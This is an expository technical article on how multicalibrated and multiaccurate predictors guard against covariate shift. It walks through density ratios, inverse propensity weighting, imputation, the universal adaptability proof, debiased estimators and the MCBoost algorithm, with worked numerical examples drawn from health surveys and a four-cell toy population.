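# Multicalibration as protection against covariate shift

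## Background: populations that differ and predictors tested on many groups

A statistical predictor is multicalibrated if its predictions are right on average within each of many overlapping subgroups of a population, even among only those members of a subgroup who received a particular prediction. Computer scientists proposed multicalibration in 2017 as a standard of fairness. Researchers have since also used it to address an old problem in statistics, which is how to draw conclusions about one population from data collected in another.

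*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) uses hospitals to illustrate that problem. An analyst studying medical trends across the United States would ideally sample patients at random from hospitals nationwide, but this is difficult and costly. Records from a single hospital are cheap, but its patients may be older or poorer than patients elsewhere, which would make their average outcome a bad estimate for the country or for another hospital. The *source* is the population that supplies the labelled data (features such as age and sex, together with the outcome of interest). A *target* is a population for which somebody later wants an estimate, and one source may have to serve many targets.

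Two American health surveys illustrate how much a population's composition can matter. Kim and colleagues use the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), with 20,050 adults, as their source and the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), with 19,738, as their target. People aged 75 or over make up 13.7% of the source and 6.8% of the target. Fifteen-year mortality is 27.7% in NHANES and 17.6% in NHIS, so using the NHANES figure for NHIS would overestimate mortality by about ten percentage points.

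### Covariate shift and the density ratio

Using data from a source population to draw conclusions about a target population requires assuming that something is the same in both. Let X be a person's features and Y the outcome. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of X differs between source and target, but the distribution of Y given X does not. For example, a 70-year-old smoker in poor health has the same chance of dying within fifteen years in either population, but one population contains more such people. Shimodaira introduced the idea in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), with sample surveys among the intended uses. Covariate shift is a strong assumption, and nobody can check it without seeing some outcomes from the target.

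The *density ratio* w(x) expresses how many times more common features x are in the target than in the source:

w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

Here Pₛ and Pₜ are the distributions of X in source and target (densities, if X is continuous). Writing Eₛ and Eₜ for averages over the two populations, the target average of Y follows in two steps:

Eₜ[Y] = Σₓ Pₜ(x) · E[Y | X = x] = Σₓ Pₛ(x) · w(x) · E[Y | X = x] = Eₛ[w(X) · Y]

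E[Y | X = x] has no subscript because we assume it is the same in the source and target populations. A target average is therefore a source average in which each person is weighted by w(x).

The two surveys provide an example, with X as age alone, divided into the six bands for which Kim and colleagues give figures. The ratio is 6.75/13.69, or about 0.49, for people aged 75 and over, and about 1.20 for those between 25 and 44. Reweighting the NHANES data by these ratios gives an estimated mortality of 20.6% for the NHIS population, so age accounts for about seven of the ten points. The other three may come from other features, such as health and income, or from a real difference in mortality between people with the same recorded features, in which case the assumption fails. The age figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

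The identity also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of person in the target also occurs in the source. Otherwise, computing w(x) would require dividing by zero. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, point out that when the two populations have no feature values in common, estimation is impossible even with exact knowledge of both distributions, because the source contains no information about outcomes at the target's feature values. Even when the populations do overlap, a few patients with large weights can make the estimate very noisy. In a source sample of a thousand, a single patient with w(x) = 50 accounts for about 5% of the total weight. One remedy, described in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), is to raise w(x) to a power. A small exponent pulls all the weights towards one, which lowers the variance but leaves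 more of the shift uncorrected.

### Two ways to estimate a target average

In practice the analyst does not know w and has to estimate it. The usual trick is to pool the records from source and target, set the outcomes aside, and train a classifier to guess which population each record came from. What the classifier estimates is the *propensity score*, e(x), the probability that a record with features x belongs to the source. Bayes' rule links it to the density ratio:

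(1 − e(x)) / e(x) = w(x) · P(target) / P(source)

If the pool contains the two populations in equal parts (equal priors), the last fraction is one and the odds (1 − e)/e are the density ratio itself. Otherwise the odds need correcting, and *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) multiplies them by the ratio of source to target sample size. With 9,000 source records and 1,000 target records, a kind of patient equally common in both populations gets odds of 1/9, and multiplying by nine gives a weight of one. The same paper then clips weights below the 5th and above the 95th percentile.

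Call the fitted score σ. *Inverse propensity score weighting* (IPSW) estimates the target mean, under equal priors, as

Eₛ[ (1 − σ(X)) / σ(X) · Y ]

Most analysts fit σ by logistic regression. The estimator is unbiased if the regression can represent the true score. Otherwise, the estimate can be off by an amount that depends on how far the fitted odds are from the true ones. Adil and Błasiok remark that this popular method had no end-to-end guarantee for finite samples. They prove one for the case where both populations belong to the same exponential family (a broad class that includes the Gaussian and Poisson distributions), but their bound on the number of samples grows with the eighth power of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error.

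The other classical method is *imputation*. The analyst uses the labelled source data to train a predictor p(x) of the outcome, and then averages its predictions over the target's unlabelled records:

Eₜ[ p(X) ]

Both methods have a long history in survey statistics, where cheap samples of volunteers have to stand in for random ones. Wu traces the imputation approach in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* to a 2007 proposal by Rivers to match each record to its nearest neighbour. Statisticians also combine the two methods into "doubly robust" estimators, which *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* explains need only one of the two underlying models to be correct.

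Reweighting and imputation both use source features, source outcomes and target features, but at different stages. For reweighting, the analyst must fit σ on the source and target features together, then return to the source outcomes, and repeat both steps for each new target. Imputation needs only the labelled source data for training, and each target then averages p over its own unlabelled records. Kim and Kern stress in *Universal adaptability*, a set of slides on the same work, that reweighting puts the burden on the target communities, some of which lack both the data and the staff for it. With imputation, a research group could instead publish one predictor for every hospital to apply. Ye and Li (2026) mention in *Multicalibration Boosting* that this also helps privacy, since the predictor's users do not need repeated access to the raw data.

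A predictor used for imputation can do well in the source and badly in the target. Adil and Błasiok show that if w(x) never exceeds B, and the predictor's average absolute error in the source is ε, then the estimated target mean is off by at most B·ε. With B = 10 and ε = 0.03, the bound is 0.3, which is too loose to be much use for a probability. In Shimodaira's analysis of model fitting, the ordinary unweighted fit is best in large samples if the model can express the true relation between X and Y. Otherwise, as is surely the case for most models of health or income, the best weight is the density ratio.

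Suppose a predictor overestimates risk by ten points for young people and underestimates it by ten points for old people. In a source population that is half young and half old, the errors cancel and the average prediction is correct. In a target population that is 90% old, the average prediction is eight points too low. The analyst could have found the problem without target data by checking the predictor's average error among old people in the source.

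### Calibration, multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Checks of this kind come from work on *calibration*. A predictor p is calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

E[ Y | p(X) = v ] = v

Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, illustrate calibration with the standard example of rain forecasts. When a calibrated forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of those days. Even a useless forecast can be perfectly calibrated, such as one that always gives the long-run frequency of rain. Calibration is also a condition on the whole population, so a model of disease risk may satisfy it almost exactly and still be badly wrong for patients with a particular uncommon medical history.

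Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) treat this as a question of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They imagine a lender whose algorithm predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage. Few people in a disadvantaged community can repay, and the algorithm gives every member the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's true average, the predictions are calibrated within the community, but the lender still rejects members who would have repaid. Checking calibration on a few broad groups, such as races or sexes, does not catch this. They therefore test the predictor on a rich collection C of overlapping subgroups, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes. They cannot include all possible subgroups, because that would require perfect predictions, which cannot be learned from a small sample.

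The test comes in two strengths. Let c(x) be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let α be a small tolerance. The predictor satisfies *multiaccuracy* if, for every c in the audit class C,

| Eₛ[ c(X) · (Y − p(X)) ] | ≤ α

It satisfies *multicalibration* if the same holds within each level v of the prediction:

| Eₛ[ c(X) · (Y − p(X)) · 1{p(X) = v} ] | ≤ α

The factor 1{p(X) = v} is 1 for people whose prediction is v and 0 for the rest. When predictions vary continuously, narrow intervals replace single values.

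Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference between multiaccuracy and multicalibration with an example. Everyone in some group has a true chance of one half, but the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half. Its average error over the group is zero, so it satisfies multiaccuracy for that group. It fails multicalibration because the outcome occurs only half the time among the people with prediction 1.

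The formulas average the error over the whole source, so they permit larger average errors for small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the source, a tolerance of 0.01 permits an average error of 0.2 inside the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by measuring the error relative to the size of the set being tested, and their learning algorithm assumes that every group exceeds some minimum share of the population.

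Neither formula requires c(x) to be 0 or 1. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) allows any function with values between −1 and 1, and Kim and colleagues allow real-valued functions in general. Such a function describes a weighted group, in which some people count for more than others. Weighting people over 75 in NHANES by 0.49 and people between 25 and 44 by 1.20, with suitable weights for the other age bands, gives NHANES the age structure of NHIS. Dividing an ordinary group's indicator by the group's share of the source gives the density ratio of a target that consists of that group alone, so testing a predictor on a subgroup is the same as testing it against a rather extreme covariate shift.

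Audits used for fairness can also test a predictor under covariate shift. If the audit class contains the odds (1 − σ(x))/σ(x) for every propensity score σ that an analyst might have fitted, each test corresponds to a possible target population, and the analyst can run all the tests on source data. Kim and colleagues use this to prove that a single predictor can nearly match IPSW in any target, a property they call *universal adaptability*. With a different error term in place of Y − p(X), tests of the same form apply to prediction sets, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability.

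These papers use "multicalibration" for different conditions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues kept the word for the condition with levels and called the other one "multi-accurate in expectation", which Kim, Ghorbani and Zou shortened to "multiaccuracy". *Universal adaptability* defines "multicalibration" by the first of the two formulas above, the one without levels. According to a footnote there, this is the weaker variant, often called multiaccuracy, and it suffices for the main theorem. Kim and Kern's slides use the word in the same way. In *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), the two conditions are the ends of a scale, with multiaccuracy as "degree-1" multicalibration and the version with prediction intervals as "full" multicalibration. Ye and Li use a single definition that covers both, with test functions that may depend on the features, on the prediction or on both. In what follows,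 *multiaccuracy* always means the condition without levels and *multicalibration* the condition with them, whichever word the original paper used.

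## Proof that one predictor gives correct averages in unseen populations

Averaging a predictor p's predictions over a target population gives the correct average outcome only if p's errors cancel out in that population. Kim and colleagues proved that an analyst can establish this in advance for a whole class of targets with one audit of p on source data.

They use IPSW as the benchmark. Let Σ be the class of propensity scores that an analyst is willing to fit, such as all logistic regressions on the recorded features. For each score σ in Σ, write c(x) = (1 − σ(x)) / σ(x) for the odds that IPSW uses as weights. A predictor p is *universally adaptable* for Σ, with an allowance of β, if for every target

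| Eₜ[Y] − Eₜ[p(X)] | ≤ | Eₜ[Y] − Eₛ[c(X) · Y] | + β

where c belongs to the score in Σ that fits this particular target best. The left side is the error of imputation, and the first term on the right is the error of IPSW.

At least one predictor meets the definition. Kim and colleagues note in their slides that the true conditional mean, m(x) = E[Y | X = x], meets it with β = 0 for any Σ. Under covariate shift, the average of m over a target is simply the target's average outcome. Learning m exactly is hopeless with more than a few features, but according to the theorem much less is enough. Let the audit class consist of the odds c of all the scores in Σ. If p satisfies multiaccuracy over that class with tolerance α, then p is universally adaptable with

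β = α + Δ(σ), where Δ(σ) = Eₛ| c(X) − w(X) |

for any σ in Σ. Δ is the *misspecification error*, the average distance between the odds of σ and the true density ratio w. If Σ contains the true propensity score, Δ is zero for that score and only α remains.

The statement assumes equal priors. The paper's main text gives the distance in Δ with the odds inverted, as σ/(1 − σ). The proof requires (1 − σ)/σ, the odds that serve as weights. The difference matters when σ is small. Scores of 0.01 and 0.001 have nearly the same σ/(1 − σ), but their weights are 99 and 999.

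### The proof

Under covariate shift, Eₜ[Y] = Eₛ[w(X) · Y]. The same reweighting works for the predictions, so Eₜ[p(X)] = Eₛ[w(X) · p(X)]. This second equation requires only overlap, since p(X) depends on nothing but the features. Subtracting one from the other gives

Eₜ[Y] − Eₜ[p(X)] = Eₛ[ w(X) · (Y − p(X)) ]

The left side is the error of the target estimate, which nobody can compute without target outcomes. The right side is an average over the source, the same one an audit of p computes when the audit function is w. If w belongs to the audit class, multiaccuracy bounds the error by α, which completes the proof. Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) call this the realizable case in *HappyMap*.

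Usually w is not in the class. Take any σ in Σ, with odds c, and split w into c and the remainder w − c:

Eₛ[ w · (Y − p) ] = Eₛ[ c · (Y − p) ] + Eₛ[ (w − c) · (Y − p) ]

Multiaccuracy bounds the first term by α. In the second term, Y and p both lie between 0 and 1, so Y − p is at most 1 in size and the whole term cannot exceed Eₛ|w − c|, which is Δ(σ). Therefore

| Eₜ[Y] − Eₜ[p(X)] | ≤ α + Δ(σ)

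The error of IPSW is never negative, so adding it to the right side keeps the inequality true and yields the theorem.

The argument doesn't use the IPSW error, so it proves slightly more than universal adaptability. The comparison with IPSW is still informative, because IPSW's error, |Eₛ[(w − c) · Y]|, is also at most Δ(σ). Either method can be more accurate in a given target population. For instance, if the errors in the weights happen to be unrelated to the outcome, IPSW is nearly exact even when Δ is large.

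The definition requires a single β for all targets, but the β in the theorem grows with the distance between w and the class. "Universal" can therefore only mean every target whose density ratio is roughly equal to some score in Σ. The theorem also concerns population averages, so a hospital that averages p over n patients adds sampling error, with a standard error of at most 1/(2√n), or 2.5 percentage points for 400 patients.

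### The converse

The identity at the start of the proof also gives the converse. Suppose that p has an error of at most α in every target whose density ratio lies in some class W. For each w in W, by the identity, this error equals |Eₛ[w(X) · (Y − p(X))]|, which is therefore at most α, so p is multiaccurate over W. Any training method that gives correct averages across a class of shifts therefore produces a predictor that is multiaccurate over that class.

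Ye and Li extend the rescaling of group indicators to any nonnegative audit function h with a positive source average C. Dividing h by C gives a density ratio for a target that contains people with features x in proportion to h(x) · Pₛ(x). A predictor that passes an audit of h with tolerance α has an error of at most α/C in that target. An audit function with negative values represents a difference between two targets. For example, if an audit function c is +1 for old people and −1 for young people, the audit compares the total error among the old with the total error among the young.

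The converse also explains why W has to be limited. If W contained every density ratio, it would include the ratios for targets in which everyone has the same features x. Keeping the error to at most α in each of those targets would require p(x) to be within α of m(x) for every x. Kim and colleagues call this requirement too strong and ask for validity only under shifts that an analyst could have modelled.

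*Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (Bruns-Smith, Xie and Feller, 2025) extends the same argument from averages to any quantity that depends linearly on m and satisfies a continuity condition. One example is the average response of household spending to a small change in income. Every such quantity has a *Riesz representer*, a function a(x) for which the quantity equals Eₛ[a(X) · m(X)]. For a target average, the representer is the density ratio. A predictor that is multiaccurate over a class of representers has an error of at most α for every quantity whose representer is in the class.

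### Combinations of audit functions

A finite list of audits covers infinitely many shifts. Suppose that the functions c₁, …, cₖ all pass with tolerance α, and that the density ratio is a combination of them, w = a₁c₁ + … + aₖcₖ. Averages are linear, so

Eₛ[ w · (Y − p) ] = a₁ · Eₛ[ c₁ · (Y − p) ] + … + aₖ · Eₛ[ cₖ · (Y − p) ]

Each average on the right is at most α in size, so the target error is at most (|a₁| + … + |aₖ|) · α.

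The sum of absolute coefficients can be large. A ratio such as 50c₁ − 49c₂ raises the tolerance 99-fold, so α = 0.01 becomes 0.99 and the guarantee is worthless. If no combination equals w exactly, the analyst can use a nearby one and add its average distance from w to the bound, as in the proof above.

This example has four source cells of equal size. The predictions come from an additive fit that starts at 0.05 and adds 0.5 for old people and 0.3 for rural people.

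| Cell | True mean | Prediction | Truth minus prediction | Target share | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, city | 0.10 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Young, rural | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Old, city | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Old, rural | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

The predictor is wrong in every cell. But its errors cancel among the young, among the old, in the city and in the country, so it is multiaccurate for age and place with α = 0. In the target, the true average is

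0.1 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.58

and the average prediction is

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.58

The source average is 0.45, so an analyst who simply carried it over would be 13 points too low.

Imputation succeeds here because the density ratio is a combination of audited functions. It equals 0.4, plus 0.8 for old people, plus 0.4 for rural people. These coefficients add up to 1.6, so if the audits had passed with a tolerance of 0.01 instead of zero, the target error could have been at most 0.016. The errors form a checkerboard and cancel in any target where the density ratios on the two diagonals have the same sum (here 0.4 + 1.6 = 0.8 + 1.2). A target made up only of old rural people does not meet this condition, and its estimate would be five points too low.

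### Weights hidden inside a regression

Weighting the source outcomes by the true density ratio also gives 0.58, so the additive fit matches the ideal reweighting without an estimate of the ratio. Han and Ding (2026), in *Imputation is all you need*, explain why this happens whenever the predictor is a least-squares regression. They study treatment effects in observational data, where analysts use the outcomes of treated people to fill in what would have happened to untreated people under treatment. The treated people are the source population and the untreated people are the target.

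Let V(x) be the list of features in the regression, which in the example are a constant, an indicator for old and an indicator for rural. Let V̄ be their average over the target, and let Q be the source average of the matrix V(X)V(X)ᵀ. Solving the least-squares equations and averaging the predictions over the target gives

(1/n) · Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) · yᵢ, with ŵ(x) = V(x)ᵀ Q⁻¹ V̄

where the sum runs over the n source records. Imputation by least squares is therefore a weighting estimator too. Its implicit weights ŵ balance the features exactly, meaning that the reweighted source has the same proportions of old and rural people as the target. In large samples, ŵ approaches the combination of features that lies closest to the true ratio. In the four-cell example the true ratio is itself such a combination, so the implicit weights approach 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6.

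Let w′ be that closest combination. Least squares makes Eₛ[w′ · (Y − p)] equal to zero, and subtracting this zero from the identity in the proof leaves

Eₜ[Y] − Eₜ[p(X)] = Eₛ[ (w − w′) · (m − p) ]

The error is an average of products, and it is zero if the features can express either the density ratio or the true mean m. Statisticians usually get this *double robustness* by combining a model of the outcome with a model of the shift. The formula also improves on the bound α + Δ, whose proof replaced the size of Y − p by its maximum of 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most the root-mean-square distance between w and w′ times the root-mean-square error of p. In the example, p has a root-mean-square error of only 0.05, so a root-mean-square distance of 0.5 between w and w′ produces an error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

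Han and Ding warn that these results depend on a linear model and on exact least squares. With regularisation or early stopping, the equations no longer hold exactly, and an ordinary neural network may not have such weights. An audit is useful for these predictors because it can check whether they meet the condition that a plain regression satisfies automatically.

### When the target is known in advance

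*Multi-CATE* (2024) observes that much of the work on covariate shift assumes the shift is known during estimation. If the analyst already has the target's records, ignoring them during training wastes information. The target may also need a density ratio that nobody thought to audit.

IPSW uses the target's records, but its estimates are only as accurate as its model of the shift. *Doubly robust estimators for generalizing treatment effects on survival outcomes* warns that its weights can become highly unstable if some kinds of patient had almost no chance of entering a clinical trial.

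A *debiased* estimator combines weights with a predictor. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts*, train a predictor p on the source, estimate the density ratio by some function ŵ, and compute

Eₜ[p(X)] + Eₛ[ ŵ(X) · (Y − p(X)) ]

Computing ŵ does not require a propensity score. Instead, the method looks for the function a that minimises Eₛ[a(X)²] − 2 · Eₜ[a(X)]. Since Eₜ[a(X)] = Eₛ[w(X) · a(X)], this expression equals Eₛ[(a − w)²] − Eₛ[w²], which is smallest when a = w. The calculation uses only features from the two populations and avoids dividing by an estimated probability that may be close to zero.

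The remaining error is Eₛ[(w − ŵ) · (m − p)], again an average of products, so the estimate is correct in large samples if either ŵ or p is correct. Unlike in plain regression, the analyst can choose the models for ŵ and p separately and fit ŵ to the target population.

The second term of the debiased estimator is an audit of p, with ŵ as the audit function. It measures the error that p would make in a target with density ratio ŵ and adds that error back. If p is multiaccurate over a class that contains ŵ, the correction is at most α and hardly changes the estimate. Multiaccuracy amounts to making these corrections beforehand for every ratio in the class. For a single known target with a well-estimated ratio, making only that target's correction is easier and needs less data.

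Chernozhukov and colleagues have to assume more than Kim and colleagues do, but they also get more. Both ŵ and p must converge to the truth, and the product of their errors must shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size. The density ratio must be bounded. In return, the estimate follows a normal distribution in large samples, which gives valid confidence intervals. With nₛ source records and nₜ target records, its variance is approximately

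Varₜ[m(X)] / nₜ + Eₛ[ w(X)² · Var(Y | X) ] / nₛ

Suppose the outcome in the four-cell example is yes or no and each population supplies 1,000 records. The standard error is then about 1.6 percentage points. IPSW has a standard error of about 2.2 points even if the analyst knows the true ratios. It weights whole outcomes, while the debiased estimator weights only the part that p fails to predict. Imputation from the additive fit also has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

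Because the formula squares the weight, a group that is rare in the source but common in the target can greatly increase the standard error. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the source and half of the target, so its ratio is 50. Among 1,000 source records, it has ten members. If the outcome is yes-or-no and as unpredictable as a coin toss, the standard error of the estimated target average is about eight percentage points. No estimator can avoid this problem without further assumptions, because only those ten records provide evidence about half of the target.

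A machine-learning predictor may look more precise than that, but only because training pulls its predictions for the ten people towards those for everyone else. Bruns-Smith and colleagues describe the resulting bias. Regularisation improves accuracy in the source by smoothing over rare combinations of features. In a target where those combinations are common, the smoothing makes the average prediction wrong and the usual confidence intervals invalid.

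They also take up a worry about multiaccuracy, which is that low bias in many targets might cost extra variance in each one. For one method it does not, at least in large samples. They start with any predictor, fit a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) to its errors in the source, and add the result to the predictor. Ridge regression, like ordinary least squares, is a weighting method in disguise. Averaging the new predictor over a target therefore gives

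Eₜ[p₀(X)] + (1/n) · Σᵢ ŵ(xᵢ) · (yᵢ − p₀(xᵢ))

where p₀ is the initial predictor and ŵ are the weights implicit in the ridge regression. This is a debiased estimator, and it equals, number for number, one that statisticians had already built for single known targets. Given a good enough initial predictor, it reaches the lowest possible large-sample variance for each target in the class separately, although the training used no target data.

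The class consists of density ratios that are linear in a fixed transformation of the features, and this transformation may have infinitely many dimensions. The class could include ratios that are linear in the last layer of a pre-trained language model, but not ratios that require fine-tuning the model. How to choose the penalty in practice is also an open problem.

Bruns-Smith and colleagues tested the method in simulations with three correlated features and three target populations. They estimated how fast the average outcome changes with one of the features. Nominal 95% intervals from ordinary ridge regression contained the true value too rarely, while intervals from the corrected version contained it close to 95% of the time with about 300 observations. They then used one corrected predictor to estimate average income at each age from 65 to 89, which would normally take 25 separate debiased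 estimates. In the ordinary ridge estimates, average income fell by $11,000 between those ages, while the corrected estimates were much flatter. The true figures are unknown, but the flatter profile agrees better with an economic model of pension income.

### Calibrating the weights instead of the predictions

An analyst with a known target can also apply the audit to the weights. In *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights*, Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2021) first explain why one should not expect correct weights for each individual. Suppose the source is the uniform distribution over strings of d bits, and the target is either the same distribution or the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator. Every true weight is 1 in the first case, but in the second, the strings that occur have weights that grow exponentially with d. Under standard cryptographic assumptions,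 no efficient algorithm can use samples to tell the two cases apart, so none can estimate the weight of each string.

They ask instead for weights that are right on average over every set in a class. Weights ŵ are *multiaccurate* if, for every such set C, the reweighted source has about the same share of people in C as the target does. Checking this takes features from both populations and no outcomes. The error of the weighted estimate is

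Eₛ[ ŵ(X) · Y ] − Eₜ[Y] = Eₛ[ (ŵ(X) − w(X)) · m(X) ]

which is small if the true mean m is a combination of the audited indicators with moderate coefficients. For a multiaccurate predictor, it is the density ratio w that has to be such a combination. The choice between the two methods thus depends partly on whether the analyst knows more about the outcome or about the shift.

A standard way to find multiaccurate weights is the maximum-entropy method, which picks the reweighting closest to the source. Gopalan and colleagues show that its weights can be badly misleading within a group. For example, suppose a medical condition is ten times as common in the target as in the source. Half of the source patients with the condition are of a type that is 19 times as common in the target, and the other half are of a type that is equally common in both. The correct weights are therefore 19 and 1, but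 swapping them still gives the correct average of 10 across source patients with the condition. However, 95% of the target patients with the condition are of the first type and would get a weight of 1. The average weight among target patients with the condition would be only 1.9, so a researcher looking for unusual increases would miss this one. This swap is artificial, but Gopalan and colleagues also construct cases in which the maximum-entropy weights themselves are wrong by an arbitrarily large factor.

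The paper's remedy is a *multicalibrated partition*, which divides the population into disjoint parts and gives everyone in a part the same weight, equal to the part's share of the target divided by its share of the source. Within each part, that weight must also be about right for the members of every audited set. Dividing the four cells only into young and old would give weights of 0.6 and 1.4. These weights fail for rural people because young rural people have a true ratio of 0.8, so the partition has to be finer. The number of parts does not depend on how many sets the class contains. *Doubly robust inference via calibration* (2024) makes a related case for calibrating weights that an analyst has already estimated, because calibration approximately balances the features across levels of the weight. Large weights then contribute to the balance instead of only inflating the variance.

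Multiaccurate weights, like multiaccurate predictions, are enough if the aim is only to estimate a target average. The table below uses the four cells to compare what each method would give with unlimited data, both in the target discussed above and in another target with slightly different ratios. Both targets are 70% old and 60% rural.

| | Ratios 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | Ratios 0.48, 0.72, 1.12, 1.68 |
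|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.580 | 0.584 |
| Imputation from the additive fit | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| IPSW, logistic regression on age and place | 0.591 | 0.584 |
| Debiased estimator with the additive fit and the IPSW weights | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| Maximum-entropy weights for age and place | 0.584 | 0.584 |

Imputation is exact for the target on the left, where the effects of age and place on the ratio are additive. On the right, the effects multiply, as a logistic regression without an interaction term requires, so IPSW and the debiased estimator are exact. On the left, the debiased estimator removes more than half of the IPSW error but does worse than the uncorrected imputation. These errors are small compared with the 13-point error from using the source average.

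The methods also differ in what an analyst can reuse. A set of weights is specific to one target but works for any outcome recorded in the source. A hospital that wants averages for fifty outcomes therefore needs to estimate its weights only once, whereas it would have to train a separate predictor for each outcome.

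## How such a predictor is built

Most off-the-shelf predictors are not multiaccurate over any rich class. The usual way to make them multiaccurate is MCBoost, an algorithm that alternates between auditing a predictor and correcting it. It is named after boosting, the machine-learning technique of adding up many simple corrections. MCBoost can start from a constant, a published risk score or a random forest that somebody else trained. It needs only the starting predictor's outputs and some labelled source data.

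### The algorithm

Ye and Li give a version that covers most earlier ones. For squared error, the analyst splits the source records into a calibration set and a validation set, chooses a tolerance α, then proceeds as follows.

1. For each calibration record, compute the residual Y − p(X), where p is the current predictor.
2. Fit a simple regression, the *auditor*, that predicts the residuals from the features. Call the fitted function h.
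3. On the validation set, compute the normalised violation ρ = |mean of h(X) · (Y − p(X))| / √(mean of h(X)²). If the auditor offers several functions, use the one with the largest numerator.
4. If ρ is at most α, stop and return p.
5. Otherwise replace p(x) with p(x) + η · h(x), where η is a step size. Move any prediction below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit, and go back to step 1.

The validation set matters because a flexible regression will fit patterns in pure noise. Such a pattern does not recur in new records, so its ρ on the validation set is close to zero.

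In the example of the four cells from the previous section, the algorithm starts by predicting the source average, 0.45, for everybody. The auditor compares old people with young people and rural people with city people. Each comparison is a function equal to +1 on one group and −1 on the other. With unlimited data, ρ is 0.25 for age and 0.15 for place, so the algorithm corrects age first.

| Cell | True mean | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
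|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, city | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Young, rural | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Old, city | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Old, rural | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

In the third round both comparisons give zero and the algorithm stops. The result is the additive fit from before.

The original version, by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, differs in some details. It multiplies predictions by a correction factor instead of adding to them, tracks cross-entropy (a loss for predicted probabilities) instead of squared error, and assumes fresh data for each round. In their experiments it stopped after 7 rounds on one set of face photographs, 5 on another and 50 on census income data.

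### Why it stops

Expanding the square shows what an update does to the error:

Eₛ[(Y − p − ηh)²] = Eₛ[(Y − p)²] − 2η · Eₛ[h · (Y − p)] + η² · Eₛ[h²]

The right side is smallest when η = Eₛ[h · (Y − p)] / Eₛ[h²]. This step reduces the squared error by exactly ρ². In the example, the reduction is 0.25² = 0.0625 in the first round and 0.15² = 0.0225 in the second. Moving predictions back into the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the error, since Y lies in that range.

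Every round before the last has ρ > α and so lowers the squared error by more than α². The squared error consists of Eₛ[(Y − m)²], which no predictor can reduce, and Eₛ[(m − p)²], which cannot fall below zero. The number of updates is therefore less than

Eₛ[(m − p₀)²] / α²

where p₀ is the starting predictor. If p₀ has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 and α is 0.01, there are fewer than 100 updates. Deng and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the algorithm may correct any function that violates the tolerance, not only the worst. They also replace Y − p with other error terms. Their proof requires a *potential function*, a quantity that every update lowers by a fixed amount and that has a lower bound. Squared error is one example.

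This argument covers only the number of rounds, but the auditor's search in each round can be the hard part for rich classes. Deng and colleagues note that this search is at least as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best-fitting function in a class when none fits perfectly.

The average error over the source falls, but the error can rise for some people. In the first round above, the prediction for old people in the city moves from 0.45 to 0.70, although the truth is 0.50. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou prove a "do-no-harm" theorem that bounds this harm for yes-or-no classification. In any group the auditor checks, the final error rate is at most three times the original rate, plus a term that is small if α is small relative to the group's share of the population. They call the bound very pessimistic and saw little harm in practice.

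### Buckets for multicalibration

The algorithm described so far enforces only multiaccuracy. To get multicalibration, the analyst divides the range of predictions into intervals, or *buckets*, and fits a separate auditor to the records in each. Each update then changes predictions only in the bucket with the worst violation. This is equivalent to using audit functions of the form h(x) · 1{p(x) in the bucket}. The squared error still falls by ρ² at each update, so the bound on the number of rounds does not change.

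In the four-cell example, suppose there are two buckets, below and above 0.5. After round 2, the lower bucket contains the young, whose predictions are 0.05 too low in the city and 0.05 too high in the country. The errors of the old cancel these over the whole source but not inside the bucket, where ρ is about 0.035. One update for each bucket brings all four predictions to their true values, so the estimate is now correct for a target made up only of old rural people, for which the additive fit was five points too low. Bucketing does not usually recover the exact values, but it does here because the buckets happen to separate the young from the old.

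The analyst can form the buckets from the current predictions or, as Kim, Ghorbani and Zou do, from those of the starting predictor. Only using the current predictions makes the final predictor multicalibrated, because with the starting predictions the algorithm checks for errors at levels that the final predictor may no longer use.

### What the auditor can correct

An auditor can correct only the errors it can represent, so the choice of auditor determines the shifts under which the final predictor is reliable. The simplest auditor fits one constant per group. It protects against shifts that change the proportions of those groups but not the make-up within each group.

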